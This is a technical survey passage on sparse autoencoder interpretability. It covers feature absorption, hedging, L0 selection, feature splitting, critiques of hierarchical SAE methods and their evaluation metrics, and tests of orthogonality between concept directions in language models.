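*Broken Latents*, a study of toy models, shows that trained SAEs find this shortcut. The data had four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs, and the SAE had eight latents, so ideally four would match the features and four would die. Only two died. Of the other two extra latents, one became a duplicate and one fired when the first two features occurred together, while those features' own latents stayed silent. A tied SAE, whose encoder reuses the decoder's directions, recovered exactly four features from the same data, so the combined latent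 came from the method. Tied SAEs don't solve the problem in general. They mixed co-occurring features when there were too few latents, and something similar to absorption persisted on Gemma-2-2B.

A composed latent takes up one slot in the dictionary and reduces the L1 penalty by about 0.59 each time its two features occur together. The penalty therefore favors composed latents for the most frequent pairs. A dictionary of specific, sensible-looking combinations may mostly reflect which attributes co-occur in the training text.

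Geometry helps distinguish a shortcut from a real conjunction. If "red triangle" is only a shortcut, its direction lies in the plane spanned by the "red" and "triangle" directions. If the model has a separate feature for red triangles, the activation also has a component outside that plane. That component is worth testing with an intervention, although a small one may just be noise or overlap with other features.

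*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) suggests judging such latents by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the codes, instead of by L0. If two independent features are each present half the time, sending them as two yes-or-no values takes 2 bits per input. Replacing them with three exclusive latents ("only A", "only B" and "both") cuts L0 from 1 to 0.75. But each of the three values is "yes" a quarter of the time, so sending them takes 2.43 bits if each is coded separately, which makes the three-latent code worse by this measure. Description length is still a property of the data, so the model does not necessarily use the shorter code.

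### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has fewer latents for combinations of features, but it distorts features in another way. When it is too small to give two correlated features separate latents, the reconstruction term tends to make one latent blend them, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging.

The animal and bird example shows why. A single latent pointing exactly in the parent's direction leaves an average squared error of 0.02 per token, all of it from the missing bird component. Tilting the latent about 13 degrees towards the child makes reconstruction slightly worse on animal tokens but much better on bird tokens, and the average error falls to 0.015. The tilted latent's cosine with the child is a little under a quarter of its cosine with the parent.

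Chanin and colleagues found almost the same ratio when they trained a one-latent SAE on two features with this relation. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never appears without the parent, so the blended latent fires no more often than a clean one. The latent picked up a negative component of the second feature when the two features tended not to occur together, and it stayed clean when they were independent.

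To test for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, while also training the original on the same text. If old latents had been hedging, they should lose the part of their direction that the new latents now cover. The hedging degree measures how much of the change in the old decoder directions lies in the space spanned by the new ones, minus the same figure for 64 random directions. The test uses the decoder because absorption doesn't change the parent latent's decoder direction.

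On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. In a separate case study that added a single latent, the new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

Random directions are a fairly weak control here. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so any two sets of trained latents probably overlap more with each other than with random directions. Latents trained on unrelated text would be a stricter comparison. The trend with dictionary size is more convincing than the score staying above zero.

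Shi and colleagues note that a model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a latent that blends them describes the model correctly. In a toy model, researchers can tell whether a blended latent is a mistake only because the model's designers specified its features.

### Choosing the wrong L0

Too few active latents can have the same effect as too few latents overall. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and prefer whichever SAE has the lower reconstruction error at a given L0. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that this comparison can favour the wrong dictionary.

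Its smallest toy model has five features, with two active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered them. A second SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. Four of its latents each took on part of the fifth feature, with a positive sign if their own feature tended to occur with it and a negative sign if it tended not to. In a language model, this could put a negative "Harry Potter" component into a latent for French poetry.

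A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent mixed features, whereas at 18 many latents were still correct. The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features held to the same L0 (4.88), so choosing between them by error would have favored the wrong dictionary.

The result also depended on whether L0 was lowered or raised during training. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 found the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and was raised kept many wrong ones. A sweep over L0 should therefore train a new SAE at each value or reach each value by lowering L0.

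Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Mixing the same feature into many latents makes their decoder directions more similar, and in the toy models the proxy was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The proxy rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and the latents' performance across more than 100 classification tasks peaked near that L0. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

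Two separate measures agree on an L0 near 200 for those layers, which makes that value plausible. However, the proxy's minimum was sometimes so broad that it could only rule out very low values. The proxy also assumes that the true features barely overlap, as they did in the toy models. If a model gives related features similar directions, the lowest average similarity may not mark the right L0.

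There may also be no single right L0, since the best value seems to depend on the concept. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. In the first-letter task, the best single latents came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and the lowest values worked best for rare letters such as Z. Those were JumpReLU SAEs of different sizes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

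### When a larger dictionary splits a feature

As a dictionary grows, a latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. This is called feature splitting, and it can look like a closer view of the model's own categories. In Gemma Scope, for example, the first-letter study found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". The model could well treat these two groups of words differently.

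Splitting also happens when the data has no finer features to find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) constructs data from two features, each a round cloud of points. A large dictionary with random directions had a lower total loss than the ideal dictionary with two latents. Shi and colleagues report that the large dictionary had 1,000 latents in 100 dimensions and that its loss was lower for every penalty weight up to about 7. Two latents can point at the centres of the clouds, but reproducing the scatter around the centres takes additional latents.

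The same work found a possible real case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The order of the names is a binary attribute, but the SAE spread it over at least ten latents, which fired on small groups of prompts with no obvious theme. The latents were more similar across repeated runs than expected by chance, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain the splitting. But a loss that rewards splitting does so in every run, so this similarity doesn't show that the latents are the model's own units.

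Added latents follow variance in the activations, which may have little to do with what the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an example from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), in which the highest-variance direction at one point in a model had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained on reconstruction gave this direction 593 latents, while one trained to preserve the model's output gave it two.

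Still, larger dictionaries do capture some real structure. Shi and colleagues report how fast reconstruction error falls with dictionary size on GPT-2 small and on random Gaussian data. The rates imply that doubling the dictionary removes about 16% of the reducible error on GPT-2 small but only about 3% on the random data. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that about a third of the latents in a doubled dictionary represent new concepts, while the rest represent old ones more sparsely.

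Endless splitting may not be inevitable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a method called VPD to break up a model's weights instead of its activations. As capacity increased eightfold, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed roughly constant. In transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation, the number kept growing. We would expect the count to level off if a method had found all the structure it could, but the plateau could also reflect VPD's own priors.

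A split is more likely to reflect structure in the model if the number of pieces levels off as the dictionary grows and if later layers respond differently to the pieces. If one piece can replace another without changing the model's output, the dictionary's added capacity is the better explanation. Methods that discourage splitting make this harder to judge. C²R, for instance, adds a penalty that pushes latents with similar directions to merge, so its training objective also favours a single broad latent.

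### Symptoms and sweeps

Training SAEs at several dictionary sizes and several values of L0 exposes most of these effects, because they respond differently.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Behaviour in a sweep |
|---|---|---|
| A general latent misses cases that a probe detects, and a narrower latent's direction contains part of the general one | Absorption | Worse with more latents and with lower L0 |
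| One latent fires where two others should, and its direction is close to their sum | Composition | Appears when there are latents to spare |
| A latent's direction shifts towards or away from new latents when they are added | Hedging | Worse with fewer latents |
| Decoder directions overlap more on average | L0 too low or too high | Lowest near a suitable L0, sometimes over a wide range |
| Several latents together detect a concept much better than the best one alone | Splitting | More pieces with more latents and with lower L0 |

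To detect splitting, the last symptom, Chanin and colleagues trained probes for each letter on its best latent, then on its best two, three and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one added less than 0.01. This test shows how many latents a concept is split across, but the SAE may have imposed the split.

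A histogram of a latent's activation levels can also reveal mixing. In *Broken Latents*, a latent that blended a child feature with its parent fired strongly when the child was present and weakly when the parent appeared alone, which produced separate peaks. The peaks are harder to see in language models, where they probably overlap, so a single smooth peak is only weak evidence that a latent isn't mixed.

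Dictionary size and L0 have to vary together, because a smaller dictionary needs a lower L0. In the toy model with 50 features, an SAE with 25 latents did best at an L0 near 7.6, not 11. Changing only the size would therefore have mixed the error from a smaller dictionary with the error from an L0 that was too high for it. Even a pattern that holds across the grid could come from sparsity, since every SAE gains from the same shortcuts.

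## Checking a hierarchy found by a method built to produce one

Absorption can make an ordinary SAE miss a hierarchy that the activations contain. Several newer methods counteract this by building a hierarchy into the dictionary or its training. A method built to return a tree will return one even if the network has none, so a researcher has to separate what the method imposes from results that could have turned out differently. This is necessary even when the trees look convincing, with "marriage" above "divorce" and "engagement", or "time" above "today" and "week".

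### What each method builds in

An early method works through the penalty. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, replaced the L1 penalty with

Σ w(g) ‖z(g)‖, summed over groups g

The researcher chooses a tree before training and assigns one latent to each node. Each group g contains a node and all its descendants, and z(g) is the vector of their activations. A penalty on the length of z(g), weighted by w(g), tends to set the whole group to zero together, so when a node is inactive, its descendants tend to be inactive too.

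In the earlier animal and bird example, with all weights at 1, the tree penalty on the faithful code for a bird token is √2 for the group with both latents plus 1 for the group with only the bird latent, or 2.41 in total. The penalty on the absorbed code is √2 for each group, or 2.83 in total. The tree penalty is therefore lower for the faithful code, whereas the L1 penalty was lower for the absorbed one. But the tree penalty also barely increases when a parent is weakly active alongside its child. When the bird latent is at 1, raising the animal latent from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the penalty, compared with 0.1 when the bird latent is off. A parent can therefore be on for nearly all of its child's inputs while contributing very little to their reconstruction.

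A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and is trained on the sum of the reconstruction errors from several nested subsets, such as the first 6,144 latents and then all 24,576. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so an early "animal" latent must still activate on birds even if there is a later "bird" latent. The SAE has no built-in tree, so the researcher looks for parent-child pairs after training.

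The nesting puts the concepts that reduce the error most into the early latents, and these are not always the most general ones. If "animal" has the value 1 on 10% of tokens, it contributes 0.10 to the average squared length of the activations. If "bird" has the value 3 on 2% of tokens, it contributes 0.18, so the latent in a one-latent inner dictionary would point mostly in the "bird" direction.

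The inner dictionary also hedges, as any narrow dictionary does. If "bird" has the value 1 again, and "fish" is equally common and never occurs with it, a single inner latent reconstructs best when it tilts about 18 degrees from "animal" towards the midpoint of its two children. On a bird token, this latent adds about 0.25 of "fish" to the reconstruction, which the outer "bird" latent must cancel with a negative "fish" component. The loss on the full dictionary reduces the tilt but doesn't remove it. In a toy experiment with three orthogonal features and one inner latent, the parent latent still contained some of both children, and each child latent contained a negative amount of the other. A positive cosine between a Matryoshka parent and its children is therefore weak evidence about the network.

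Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the tree into the architecture. Their H-SAE attaches a small SAE to every latent of a TopK SAE:

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)), summed over the k active top-level latents

Here Vⱼ maps the activation into a space of a few dimensions, SAEⱼ selects one of 16 or 64 child latents there, and Uⱼ maps the result back. A child can contribute only when its parent is active, and siblings are mutually exclusive because SAEⱼ selects only one.

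*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds a feature forest from four SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, trained together on the same activations. Every 5,000 steps, the method assigns each latent a parent, which is the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. An extra loss term penalises the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. Training also randomly replaces some parents with their children. A child can still fire without its parent, but the loss discourages this.

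Feature splitting can occur without an underlying hierarchy. In the earlier example, a large dictionary split two round clouds that had no finer parts. Luo and colleagues' description of splitting as "direct evidence of the underlying hierarchy represented in the model" is therefore too strong. The forest's size isn't evidence of a hierarchy either, because the method gives every latent a parent except the 20% with the weakest matches, however weak the matches are overall.

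*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each child latent one parent and uses a gate to set the child to zero whenever that parent is off. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at successive levels of the tree, much as a Matryoshka SAE does. The method also periodically assigns latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error per child. This assignment doesn't depend on the latents' meanings or directions.

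| Method | Guaranteed | Favoured | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree penalty | The shape of the tree | A parent that is on, perhaps faintly, with its child | Whether a branch has a common meaning |
| Matryoshka SAE | An order among the latents | Early latents that stay on with later ones and tilt towards them | Which latents form pairs |
| H-SAE | No child without its parent, one selected child per parent | Top-level latents that reconstruct well alone | Whether children are coherent and narrower than their parent |
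| Feature forest | Four levels, a parent for 80% of the latents below the top | Parents that match the sum of their children | Whether a child is narrower or a near-copy |
| Tree SAE | No child without its parent | Parent directions that help reconstruct the child's inputs | Whether a child is a special case of its parent |

### Coverage under a gate

Before Tree SAE, researchers usually looked for parents with activation coverage (the share of a child's inputs on which the parent is also on) or a close variant of it. A gate replaces the child's activation with

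child × (1 if the parent is on, 0 if it is off)

Every input that activates a gated child also activates its parent, so coverage is 100% for any assignment of children to parents, including a random one. The only exception is a child that never fires, whose coverage is undefined.

Dividing coverage by the parent's base rate (the share of all inputs on which it fires) corrects for parents that fire often. The ratio is 1 when the two latents fire independently.

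| Pair | Parent's base rate | Coverage | Coverage ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated latents, no gate | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| The same two latents with a gate | 5% | 100% | 20 |
| "Animal" and "bird", faithful code | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| "Animal" and "bird", absorbed code | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| A dense parent and any child it covers | 20% | 100% | 5 |

The gated pair is unrelated in the activations, yet it matches the real hierarchy on coverage and has a higher ratio. Under a gate, the ratio always equals 1 divided by the parent's base rate, so it only measures how rarely the parent fires.

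In a Tree SAE, a researcher can partly avoid this problem by computing coverage from the child's activation before the gate. High coverage would then be evidence for the pair, because the loss doesn't push the encoder to keep that activation at zero on inputs where the gate blocks the child anyway. For the same reason, low coverage is only weak evidence against the pair.

### Dense parents and faint parents

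Without a gate, coverage can turn out low, but some pairs with high coverage are still false. Cao and colleagues describe two such cases from Tree SAEs they trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small.

Latent 3098 in a four-level Tree SAE fires on about 20% of test tokens. It points close to the direction in which the activations vary most, and Cao and colleagues found no interpretable meaning in the tokens that activate it. But it had perfect coverage of most of the more specific latents, meaning it fired whenever they did, so coverage alone would make it the parent of much of the dictionary. Dividing coverage by the parent's firing rate gives a ratio of 5 for these pairs. A parent that fires on 1% of tokens and covers only 80% of its child's inputs has a ratio of 80, so it ranks well ahead of latent 3098 by the ratio despite its lower coverage.

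A ratio of 5 with full coverage still indicates statistical dependence. If an unrelated latent fired on 100 tokens, there would be essentially no chance that all of them were among the 20% on which the dense latent fires. But the dependence might come from a broad property of the text or from the geometry of the activations, and neither would make the child a subtype of the parent.

Latent 1343, in a two-level Tree SAE, fires mainly on time words such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Cao and colleagues looked at three latents identified as its children by coverage. Two were more specific time latents, but the third, latent 15275, fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". It had perfect coverage because latent 1343 was weakly active on those political words. Dividing coverage by the parent's base rate doesn't help, since every child with full coverage of the same parent gets the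 same ratio.

This is the same faintly active parent that the tree penalty penalizes only slightly, but in a network with a gate. Counting any positive activation as "on" hides both this problem and partial absorption. Cao and colleagues found the same problem without a gate, in a Matryoshka SAE where one of two latents with coverage of about 0.98 was unrelated to the parent.

### Adding a test of direction

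To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. They train a linear probe to tell the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens and treat the probe's direction, p, as the concept's true direction. The pair's reconstruction score is

min(p · child direction, p · parent direction)

with all directions at length 1. Both latents have to point towards the concept for the score to be high. The score was low for the political latent under the time latent and high for the two real time children. The dense latent also failed: its direction was only weakly related to the probes for the ten children that Cao and colleagues examined.

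Direction alone isn't enough to identify a parent. One of the two time children, latent 7487, represents "Monday". Latent 4002 matched its probe slightly better than latent 1343 did, but latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as number prefixes. It shares some spelling with "Monday" but has nothing to do with time, and coverage rules it out as a parent.

Cao and colleagues then sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted the pairs in which both latents ranked among the five closest to the probe, out of about 24,000. Tree SAEs had substantially more of these pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs. But the training loss favours this result. For one parent and one child whose directions are nearly orthogonal, the two losses are approximately

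ordinary loss: 1 − P² − C²

Tree SAE loss: 2 − 2P² − C²

where P and C are the cosines of the parent and child directions with the concept. An unrelated parent with a perfect child (P = 0, C = 1) has an ordinary loss of 0, the lowest possible. Its Tree SAE loss is 1, and moving the parent towards the concept lowers it. The minimum is at P = 1 and C = 0, where the parent has taken over the child's concept entirely. A parent with many children has to compromise among them, which is the same pressure that tilts the inner latents of a Matryoshka SAE.

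The probe could add to the circularity. Its positive examples are tokens on which the gated child fires, and the gate lets the child fire only when the parent does. Suppose the method assigned a "French" latent to a "time" parent. The gated child would fire only on French time words, and a probe for those words would probably point partly towards "time". An arbitrary pair could pass the test this way, at least when the parent fires strongly.

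The condition is still more informative than coverage because a Tree SAE can fail it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in their trees fail it.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements, with a score for each. The first concerns single latents, the next two concern the shape of the hierarchy, and the last four concern how parent and child latents fire together.

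| Requirement | Score | Random reference |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Similarity among the images that activate a latent | Similarity of two random images |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's | 0.5 |
| Sibling similarity | Similarity between the typical images of a parent's children | Average over all latents of the same SAE |
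| Activation implication | Share of the child's inputs on which the parent is on | None |
| Activation dominance | When both are on, how often the parent is at least as strong | 0.5 |
| Frequent refinement | Share of the parent's inputs on which some child is on | None |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's level and its strongest child's, when any child is on | None |

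The interpretability score, also called monosemanticity, is

Σ aᵢaⱼ sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ, summed over pairs of images i and j

where aᵢ is the latent's activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, eᵢ is the image's embedding and sim is the cosine. A latent for one breed of dog should score higher than a latent for animals, so Grandien and colleagues take a lower score to mean a more abstract latent. They checked this on the classes of ImageNet, a photograph collection with a hierarchy made by people, and the child scored higher than its parent in 94% of pairs.

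A latent can also score low because it responds to unrelated inputs. Judged on abstractness alone, a meaningless dense latent would therefore pass as the parent of almost any coherent child, so the sibling score is needed to rule it out. Activation implication is the same quantity as coverage and has the same weaknesses.

Some requirements need not hold on every input. A model may be more confident that it sees an egg than that the egg came from a chicken, so a child can reasonably be stronger than its parent. Grandien and colleagues require dominance and correlation only on average.

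They applied the scores to six types of SAE:

- **TopK** has no hierarchical prior.
- **ArchMSAE** is a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, the kind described above.
- **ActMSAE** nests sparsity instead. It uses one dictionary but has to reconstruct with several numbers of active latents, from 64 up to all 6,144.
- **EWG-SAE** divides the latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties.
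- **MP-SAE** picks latents one at a time, each fitted to what the earlier ones left unexplained.
- **H-SAE** has the explicit tree of Muchane and colleagues.

All six had about 6,144 latents and an L0 of 64, with three seeds each. The activations came from three image encoders: CLIP, which learns from images with captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images.

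Only H-SAE supplies a tree, so Grandien and colleagues constructed one for each of the other methods. They linked a parent to a child when the parent was on for at least 90% of the child's total activation. They removed small isolated pieces, redundant links and any latent with more than 5% of the dictionary as its children. They computed the scores on separate images. The 90% rule makes activation implication high in every constructed graph, and the gate does the same in H-SAE, so that score can't distinguish a good hierarchy from a bad one.

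### An explicit tree and a plain TopK SAE

The number of latents in each graph already separates what a method fixes from what depends on the data.

| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 833 | 854 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 465 | 1,096 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 428 | 639 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 6,137 | 6,137 |

H-SAE has 361 parents with 16 children each, and it would have them even if it were trained on random noise. Its design also makes parents and children fire together consistently. But its abstractness score was near zero, far below the random reference of 0.5, so almost every child looked more abstract than its parent. In fact, most of the children were incoherent. For example, one parent responded to pictures of the environment and pollution, but the images that most activated one of its children had no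 visible theme.

Sibling similarity needs a separate reference for each SAE. On CLIP, the average similarity between any two latents was 0.85 in the H-SAE and about 0.6 in the TopK SAE. So a sibling similarity of 0.8 would be well above average in the TopK SAE but below average in the H-SAE.

The plain TopK SAE did better on meaning. On CLIP, about a third of its latents entered the graph, with strong scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. This is fairly good evidence of structure that the method didn't impose, because sparsity favours absorption, which would hide such structure. Chance is also unlikely to explain the result. If a latent fires on 20 images, the probability that an unrelated latent with a base rate of 20% fires on at least 18 of them is about 3 in 100 billion. The graph could still reflect which things appear together in photographs.

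The TopK graph did much worse on how its latents fire. Parents often fired more weakly than their children, parent and child activations correlated poorly, and most of the time when a parent fired, none of its children in the graph did. Grandien and colleagues call part of this soft absorption, in which the parent's activation tends to be lower when the child's is higher, though both stay active. Every method they scored, including H-SAE, had many groups with this pattern.

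The comparison is somewhat unfair to H-SAE. The constructed graphs leave out latents without a good match, while H-SAE must place all of its latents in the tree. H-SAE may also have trained badly on these images. It explained 0.74 of the variance on DINOv2, against 0.80 for TopK, whereas Muchane and colleagues, who used a billion activations and far more parents, found that it reconstructed text activations better than TopK did. The result shows that children can be meaningless even when the co-activation pattern is perfect, but it doesn't show that H-SAE always produces meaningless children.

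ActMSAE was the only method with a substantial hierarchy below the second level. Its parent and child latents fired together more often than those in the TopK SAE. Its top level was clearly more general than the next, but deeper levels differed little in specificity. About 1,700 of its latents on CLIP overlapped so much with a sibling that more than half of the images activating either one activated both. Some of the extra depth therefore probably comes from near-duplicate latents.

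The empty MP-SAE graphs are no better evidence that the encoders lack a hierarchy. The graph depends on latents firing together, and matching pursuit makes similar latents less likely to do so because each step removes what the chosen latent explains. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by the similarity of their activation levels instead, MP-SAE produced a graph of 504 latents on CLIP. Its parents were at least as strong as their children on 94% of shared inputs, so the graph would look excellent if only this dominance score were reported. But the parents were on for only 12% of the children's inputs, and the abstractness score was 0.03.

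Scores differed more consistently by type of SAE than by encoder, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that training methods cause most of the problems. But some individual groupings seem to come from the encoder. In the CLIP hierarchy, a "pool" latent sat above swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These scenes look different but share a word, and CLIP learned from captions. A reviewer expecting a sensible taxonomy might reject this branch, but it is better evidence about CLIP than a tidy branch that any collection of photographs would produce.

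### The case for a hierarchical prior

There are good reasons to build hierarchy into a dictionary. Muchane and colleagues build on Park and colleagues' finding that language models represent "corgi" roughly as a vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. If this structure is common, a flat dictionary must either repeat the "dog" direction in every breed's latent or use an extra active latent.

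These methods have measured benefits. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents and showed less absorption on the first-letter task. It also used more similar latents for the same sentence in different languages. The sets of the eight strongest latents for English and French differed by 8.4 members on average, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE. Sets with no overlap would differ by 16. The feature forest's largest dictionary had an absorption score of 0.078, compared with 0.156 for an independently trained SAE, and explained variance barely differed. Tree SAEs reconstructed better than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs and had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs.

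Lower absorption makes a dictionary more useful, since a general latent that stays on in specific cases is a better detector. The first-letter labels come from outside the method, so this evidence is less circular than coverage. But a gate stops a child latent from replacing its parent even in a badly chosen tree, so the improvement doesn't establish that the tree matches the model's hierarchy.

Better reconstruction is even weaker evidence for the hierarchy. H-SAE adds 16 or 64 child latents to every parent, and this added capacity should improve reconstruction somewhat. Reconstruction also doesn't track hierarchy across methods. In tests by Cao and colleagues, MP-SAE reconstructed best but had more absorption than TopK. On CLIP, MP-SAE explained 0.94 of the variance and TopK explained 0.89, but MP-SAE's hierarchy graph was empty.

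An ablation by Muchane and colleagues shows that the H-SAE architecture guarantees little about meaning. They trained H-SAEs on Gemma's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. The latents made sense only after whitening, a transformation that gives every direction equal variance. Without whitening, the tree had the same shape but its contents were incoherent. Even with whitening, the selected child was often almost inactive. For the word "Queen", for example, a parent latent for "king" words had an activation of 0.53, while its selected "crown" child had an activation of about −0.001. Counting selected children would record this child as a refinement even though it contributed practically nothing.

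### Comparisons without a shuffled tree

A shuffled-tree control keeps the method and the number of children per parent but assigns children to parents at random. Luo and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Grandien and colleagues don't report one. In their main experiments, Muchane and colleagues compare H-SAE with a flat SAE and show the hierarchy itself through selected examples.

Luo and colleagues come closest, with a forest they assembled from independent SAEs after training. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the parent was on for 77% of a child's inputs in their jointly trained forest and 66% in the assembled one. The difference shows that the extra loss works as intended. The 66% is more interesting, because no loss term linked those latents. With about 50 active latents among at least 2,048 possible parents, a parent drawn at random would be on for at most about 2.4% of a child's inputs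 on average.

Much of that gap could come from near-copies, though. Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn similar latents, and matching by encoder direction pairs them. A "Monday" latent in one dictionary and a "Monday" latent in the next would fire together almost perfectly without forming a hierarchy. A comparison with random children would measure how much the matching contributes overall, but distinguishing hierarchy from duplication also requires checking that the child is narrower than its parent.

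The other evidence for the forest has a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues plotted the activations that trigger sibling latents and found them closer together than those of an unrelated latent, which they interpret as the hierarchy showing up in the model's own geometry. But siblings share a parent because their encoder directions resemble it, so they would tend to fire on nearby activations even if the model had no such hierarchy. A fairer comparison would use latents that have different parents but equally similar encoder directions.

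When they limited each parent to two children, the average number of mismatched parent activations rose from 21.3 to 22.8. They also infer from this that concepts in language models naturally have more than two branches. But the limit forces some latents under a less similar parent, which would increase mismatches even if the model had no hierarchy.

To test whether the pairs were related in meaning, Luo and colleagues gave a language model examples from 5,000 parent-child pairs and asked whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. Positive answers were more frequent for the trained forest than for the assembled one. Repeating the test on randomly paired latents would show the model's false positive rate.

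## Checking orthogonality between concept directions

Some of the hierarchical methods above draw on the claim that the direction separating birds from other animals is orthogonal to the direction for "animal". A small cosine between the two directions is weak evidence for this, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal.

### The random baseline

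The cosine of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d products, each with mean zero and variance 1/d², so the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 2,048, the width of the language model Gemma-2B, the standard deviation is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.043 and 0.043.

Checking a whole dictionary requires its own baseline, because the largest of many cosines is much bigger than a typical one. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour usually has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.13.

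These figures assume that the vectors use all dimensions equally, which real activations don't. If 100 dimensions carried all the variance in equal shares, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 1/√100, or 0.1, however many dimensions the layer had. A cosine of 0.06 would then be unremarkable, although it would be a clear departure from chance under the equal-use assumption.

### The claim about hierarchies

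Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive right angles from a definition of what a concept vector should do. They study the last step of a language model, which compares a vector λ(x) for the context with an unembedding vector γ(y) for each possible next token:

P(y given x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Adding the vector for "animal" to the context should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of any two animal words. If the vector also raised the probability of mammal words relative to bird words, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and, with a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero.

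The difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors represents a choice among animals, which the "animal" vector must leave alone. With an inner product that makes such concepts orthogonal, this gives

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

A child's vector is then its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to the parent's vector. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} becomes a polytope, a shape with one corner per member. If the model can set the members' probabilities freely, the shape is a simplex, which for three members is a triangle.

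As noted earlier, a model's coordinates can change without any change in its behaviour, and angles change with them. Park and colleagues fix the coordinates by whitening, so that every direction has equal variance:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

The justification comes from their earlier work on concepts that a model can vary independently, such as a text's language and the sex of its subject. They looked for an inner product that makes such concepts orthogonal and estimated it by whitening. Without whitening, the predicted right angles disappear in Gemma-2B.

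They took their categories from WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words have a large average and a small spread.

The cosine between a parent's vector and its child's refinement was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, and Park and colleagues found the same in LLaMA-3-8B. They also fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. Related categories such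 as "bird" and "mammal" had clearly positive cosines, as they should if both contain the "animal" vector, and shuffling removed this similarity too.

Another of their tests restates the projections in other units, although it looks like an intervention on the model. Adding the normalised plant-to-animal vector to a context raised the score of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the score of reptiles relative to mammals by only −0.06. At the final layer, this change is just the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, whatever the context. The vectors were also estimated from the same words that the test used, with a method that favours directions along which those words have similar projections. Even so, the standard deviation for individual mammal-reptile pairs was 1.22, so "the same dot product for every animal"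 holds only roughly.

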